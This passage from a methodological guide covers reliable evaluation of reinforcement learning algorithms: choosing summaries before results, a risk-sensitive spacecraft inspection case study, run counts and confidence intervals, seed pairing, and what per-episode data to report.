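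### Choosing the summary after seeing the results

A researcher with several defensible summaries can pick the one that favours a new method. Suppose two algorithms are equally good and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a false difference. With four independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false difference is 19%. If the researcher can also choose among five sets of tasks, there are 20 comparisons and the chance rises to 64%. Summaries of the same returns are correlated, which usually lowers these chances, but not all the way to 5%.

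The choice of tasks alone can determine which algorithm ranks higher. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) compares DQN and Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games, using the interquartile mean and five runs per game, and finds that their ranking can change with the subset.

Patterson and colleagues warn against adopting a robust summary such as the interquartile mean merely because it needs fewer runs. They also note that choosing hyperparameters introduces the same bias as keeping the best of several policies, and that this bias grows with the number of configurations tried. Rerunning the chosen configuration on new seeds gives an unbiased estimate of its performance, but the researcher may still have missed a better one.

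The remedy is to choose the main comparison before running it. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which presents a method for learning from comparisons between attempts, registered the statistical test, the correction for multiple comparisons and the decision rule in advance for all its main claims, and used separate seeds for tuning and evaluation. To test whether its method performs as well as GRPO, it required the two to differ by no more than 10% of GRPO's improvement over a random policy. It didn't rely on the absence of a significant difference, which may only mean that there were too few runs.

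Researchers who register an analysis plan can still report an unexpected second cluster of returns, as long as they label the finding as exploratory and test it on new runs. The registered summary can still be a poor choice. For example, a plan that specifies the median can miss a failure in 25% of episodes.

Someone choosing which policy to show in a video has the same freedom. Rather than the best run, *WATERFALL* shows the one whose mean return is closest to the median of all runs. This fairly represents a typical result, but viewers won't see the failures of the worst run.

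### What a safer tail cost in one case

In October 2026, Adam Abdin measured a tradeoff between mean reward and the tail of the reward distribution in *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated spacecraft has 25 days to inspect satellites or debris in low Earth orbit. It starts at one of five targets and can usually reach only some of the other four. An ordinary inspection earns the target's value, between 1 and 4 points. A high-risk inspection earns 2.5 points more if it succeeds, but it has a 15% chance of failing and losing 8 points. For a target worth 2.5 points, choosing the high-risk inspection raises the expected reward by 0.55 points.

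The agent uses QR-DQN to predict 200 quantiles of the return for each possible target, then chooses the target for which the predicted mean minus $\lambda$ times the predicted variance is highest. Abdin trained three agents for each value of $\lambda$ and tested them all on the same 4,000 missions. A mission counts as a loss if its total return is negative.

| Policy | Mean return | Variance | 10% quantile | Mission losses | Targets inspected |
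|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.01 | 34.0 | −1.99 | 13.1% | 2.47 |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% | 2.99 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% | 2.77 |
| $\lambda = 0.3$ | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% | 2.52 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.3 avoided about 40% of the mission losses and lowered the mean return by about a quarter. The worst return in 12,000 tests improved from −22.6 to −14.8. Total return fell by about 43 points for each loss avoided, and an average mission earns about 9. The first step, from 0 to 0.1, lowered total return by about 39 points per avoided loss, and the second by about 47.

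Whether the cautious policy's better tail justifies its lower mean depends on what the reward leaves out. The reward already deducts 8 points for a failed inspection, so an operator who regards the rewards as utilities should choose $\lambda = 0$. The most cautious policy even has a lower mean than random choice. An operator for whom a lost mission has further consequences, such as the end of a contract, might still accept the lower mean. Neither policy stochastically dominates the other, because the cautious one has a lower mean but a better tail.

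The study also shows why variance is an incomplete measure of risk. Because each mission has only 4 to 24 possible routes, Abdin could calculate the frontier, which is the highest mean return achievable at each level of variance. The frontier policy with a variance of 20.5 loses 11.6% of missions. The learned policy, with a variance of 20.2, has a mean a few percent below the frontier but loses 7.5% of missions. The frontier policy minimises the variance over all missions, which includes differences between rich and poor sets of targets. The learned policy penalises the variance it predicts from the current situation, which comes mostly from high-risk inspections.

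With independent missions, an 80% chance of detecting the difference in mean return between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.3$ would require about 93 tests of each policy, while the same chance of detecting the difference in losses would require about 490. Abdin's 4,000 missions are ample for both, but three training runs per setting are too few to find rare bad runs reliably. If one run in ten produced a much worse policy, three runs would miss it 73% of the time. The reward was also designed to make risky inspections attractive on average, so the reduction in mean return from safer behavior could be quite different in another task.

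### The computing cost of reliable comparisons

For two algorithms whose run scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% level takes about

$$n \approx 15.7\,\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\Big)^2$$

training runs per algorithm. If $\sigma$ is 5 points, that means 16 runs for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Here $\sigma$ has to be the standard deviation between training runs. Using the noise between repeated tests of one policy would make the answer far too small.

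Very small numbers of runs are especially uninformative because the standard deviation is also uncertain. The usual formula for normally distributed scores gives a 95% confidence interval that extends 9 standard deviations to either side of the mean with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *CRAX*, a set of safety tasks for simulated robots. Their intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and only slowly after that, so they used ten, although ten runs can still miss a rare failure.

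Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how often such intervals are wrong. They ran eight standard algorithms on fourteen classic environments, about 334,000 times for each combination of algorithm and environment and some 37 million times in total, and treated the results as the truth. Then they simulated 1,000 smaller studies of each size. They concluded that, with all environments weighted equally, a study needs at least 100 runs per combination before its 95% intervals are trustworthy. Even then the intervals were about 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, too wide to separate similar algorithms.

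Jordan and colleagues also tried a weighting that prevents any algorithm from ranking first only because the weights favor it. With it, the intervals were reliable at a little over ten runs, but only because they were so wide that those of many algorithms overlapped. Influential papers have often used one, three or five runs per environment, and Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation.

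The figure of 100 applies to their task of ranking several algorithms over many environments with bootstrap intervals. Answering a narrower question can take much less computation. They found that the best algorithm is easier to identify when fewer are compared, unless the top ones perform similarly, and that adding environments reduces the uncertainty. They mainly recommend relying less on rankings and more on controlled experiments that explain why an algorithm works. They also prefer the mean to robust summaries when reliability matters, because the mean includes the lower tail.

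The number of runs needed also depends on the statistical method. On the simple task PuddleWorld, where about 5% of DQN runs fail badly, Patterson and colleagues needed up to 1,000 runs to distinguish DQN from another algorithm when they used an interval that requires very few assumptions. They needed only 30 with a bootstrap interval, which is computed by repeatedly sampling from the observed runs, but the bootstrap depends more on those runs being representative.

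Pairing can reduce the number of runs without making such assumptions. If each run of one algorithm shares a seed with a run of the other, the variance of the difference between their scores is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between paired scores. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs required. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) recommends this design for simulations in which computing time limits the number of runs. Pairing helps only if shared randomness makes the scores rise and fall together. Patterson and colleagues explain how a program can accidentally remove this correlation. Networks of different sizes draw different amounts of random numbers when they are initialized, so with one global seed the two agents face different starting situations. Using separate seeds for the agent and the environment prevents this.

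Faster simulators reduce computing time more directly. *CRAX* runs on graphics processors, and training on it is up to 200 times as fast as on comparable benchmarks that use ordinary processors. Testing seven safety methods on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten runs each, takes 1,680 training runs of 500 million steps. Running 1,000 test episodes of 1,000 steps each would take only 0.2% as many steps as one of these training runs.

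Many researchers still don't report even the basic step of repeating training runs. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, found that 38 did not discuss multiple training runs and only 22 analysed the variation between runs. It recommends at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Test sets can also be too small. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the test set grew from 36 samples to 500.

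### What to report

The right set of measurements depends on the decision, and so does the thing to repeat:

| | Research comparison | Deployment decision | Debugging session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Training runs | Episodes of the chosen policy | Episodes from selected starting conditions |
| Main result | Difference in means with a confidence interval | Mean utility, and an upper limit on the rate of a defined failure | Location and cause of the failures |
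| Also report | Each run's score, range across runs, results per task | CVaR at a level the user has chosen, results per situation | Returns by run and situation, episode lengths, parts of the reward |
| Main cost | 16 to 99 runs per algorithm in the example above | 299 episodes to rule out a 1% failure rate if none fails, about 1,500 to measure it | Reruns and reading time |

Before starting a comparison, researchers should write down their choice of tasks, main summary and number of runs. Those who can do only five runs can still publish them if they show all five scores and make no claim about rare failures. A tolerance interval is useful for readers who will train an agent themselves. Patterson and colleagues advise against showing a standard error alone, because readers can mistake it for a 95% confidence interval, which is much wider.

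Before testing a policy for deployment, the user has to define a failure and an acceptable failure rate. A policy that passes 299 episodes without a failure has a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing the same thing takes 473 episodes if the plan allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. An evaluator who starts with the short test and extends it only after a failure no longer has 95% confidence, because the policy has had more than one chance to pass. When failures are too rare to measure in a practical number of episodes, an evaluator can test difficult situations more often than they occur in use, then weight the results by how common those situations are.

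Debugging doesn't require a representative sample or a confidence interval, so an engineer can go straight to the worst episodes, the best ones and a few ordinary ones for comparison. The main constraint is the attention a person can give them. A failure rate calculated from episodes chosen this way would be meaningless.

All three uses benefit from raw data for every episode. Readers can calculate a CVaR, a new pass mark or a crossing point from the returns, but not from a published mean and standard error. They can also check whether other summaries would have been less favourable. At 100 bytes per episode, the 160,000 returns that Kleuker and colleagues averaged for a single algorithm variant would fill 16 megabytes, which is trivial compared with the computation needed to produce them.

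Each row should contain the episode's return, its length, how it ended and the separate parts of its reward. It should also label the task, starting situation, training run and checkpoint, because without these labels nobody can trace failures to a situation or a training run.
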